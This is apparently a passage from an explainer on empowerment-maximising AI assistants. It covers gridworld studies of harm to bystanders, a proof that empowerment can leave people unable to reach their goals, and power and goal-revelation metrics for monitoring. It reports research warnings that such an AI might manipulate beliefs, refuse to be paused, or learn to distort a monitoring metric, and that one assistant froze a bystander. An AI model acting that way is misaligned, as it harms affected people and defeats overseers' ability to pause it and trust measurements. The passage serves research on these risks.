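Empower's suggestions were also about half as long, so people may have preferred fewer and shorter interruptions. The comparison can't separate this from the benefit of stopping at decisions. The study with people used an η of 4 instead of 0.32, which lowers the probability limit from 80% to about 6%. Ellis and colleagues chose the new value after a pilot study, so the method still needed some tuning by hand.

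### What happens to everyone else?

An assistant that widens one person's options can narrow another's. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, tested this in five-by-five grid worlds with a user, a bystander and an assistant that could move boxes. They compared the bystander's empowerment with its level when the assistant acted at random. The table shows how often the bystander lost empowerment, with 100 random layouts in each row:

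| What the assistant can do | Assistant maximizes the user's empowerment | Assistant infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The problem is therefore not specific to empowerment, and inferring goals was clearly worse when the assistant had more power. Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-inferring assistant froze the bystander because it treated the bystander's movements as interference. The empowerment assistant already assumed that the bystander would move at random, so it had less reason to freeze the bystander. These rates count any loss, however small.

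Some of the harm came from the assistant doing nothing. In one layout, the bystander started trapped in a corner, and the assistant left the box in place because moving it wouldn't have helped the user. Yang and colleagues also proved that a bystander loses empowerment overall if the assistant chooses actions that increase the user's options but reduce the bystander's often enough that the losses outweigh any gains elsewhere.

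The obvious remedy is to maximize the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. Yang and colleagues tried this in 106 layouts where the original assistant had harmed the bystander. The bystander's empowerment rose in 52% of them and didn't change significantly in the rest, but the user achieved fewer goals. Someone also has to decide how much weight to give each person's empowerment.

### Options that serve no goal

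*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, November 2026) proves that maximizing a person's empowerment can leave them unable to reach any of their goals. In the paper's example, a person has four possible goals and three steps to reach one. The assistant can either let the person pursue the goals or give them a board of seven switches that affect nothing else.

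With the board, the person can flip one of seven switches or none at each of three steps, so there are 8³, or 512, possible histories. With the goals available, the person can reach one of four goals at one of the three steps, or reach none, which makes 13 histories.

| Assistant's choice | Person's empowerment | Goals within reach |
|---|---|---|
| Board works, goals blocked | 9 bits | 0 of 4 |
| Goals available, board frozen | 3.70 bits | 4 of 4 |

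An assistant that maximizes empowerment chooses the board, and adding switches or steps can make the board's advantage arbitrarily large. This is the same problem as the controllable toy, except that the assistant now gives the toy to someone else.

The alternative is to measure whether people can get what they want. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, define a person's individual power as

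power = log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ

where C(g) is the probability that the person would reach goal g if they tried, possibly discounted for delay, and ζ is a number above 1 that favours reliable success. With ζ at 2, two certain goals give a power of 1, while four goals with a 50% chance each give 0.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues connect this measure to empowerment through goal revelation, the mutual information between a person's goal and what then happens. They prove that

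a minimum set by individual power ≤ goal revelation ≤ empowerment

when the goals are equally likely and no outcome satisfies two of them. If people can reliably reach many different goals, an observer can tell from the outcome which one they wanted, and this is only possible if their actions have enough influence. High empowerment is therefore necessary for this kind of power but doesn't guarantee it.

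High goal revelation doesn't guarantee that people get what they want either. If a person can choose between two outcomes with 90% reliability and somebody secretly swaps the buttons, the outcome still provides 0.9 bits of information about what they wanted, but they never get it.

The best of 50 states by empowerment was also the best by goal revelation only 58% of the time, even in 1,000 random worlds without useless switches or swapped buttons.

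Measuring individual power requires some of the work that empowerment was supposed to avoid. Somebody has to list the possible goals, and the assistant has to predict how the person would pursue each one, though it doesn't have to infer which goal the person holds. In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), Heitzig and Potham also warn that an AI maximizing this kind of measure might manipulate people's beliefs, sometimes refuse to be paused, or shift power from one person to another, when this raises the total.

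Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also propose monitoring deployed assistants, using records of how often people achieve their goals and how often they would by chance. With 16 possible goals and a chance rate of 1 in 16, an 80% success rate would imply at least 2.5 bits of goal revelation. They advise against using this number as a reward, because an assistant trained on it could learn to distort the measurement. The method also requires recording what each person was trying to do.
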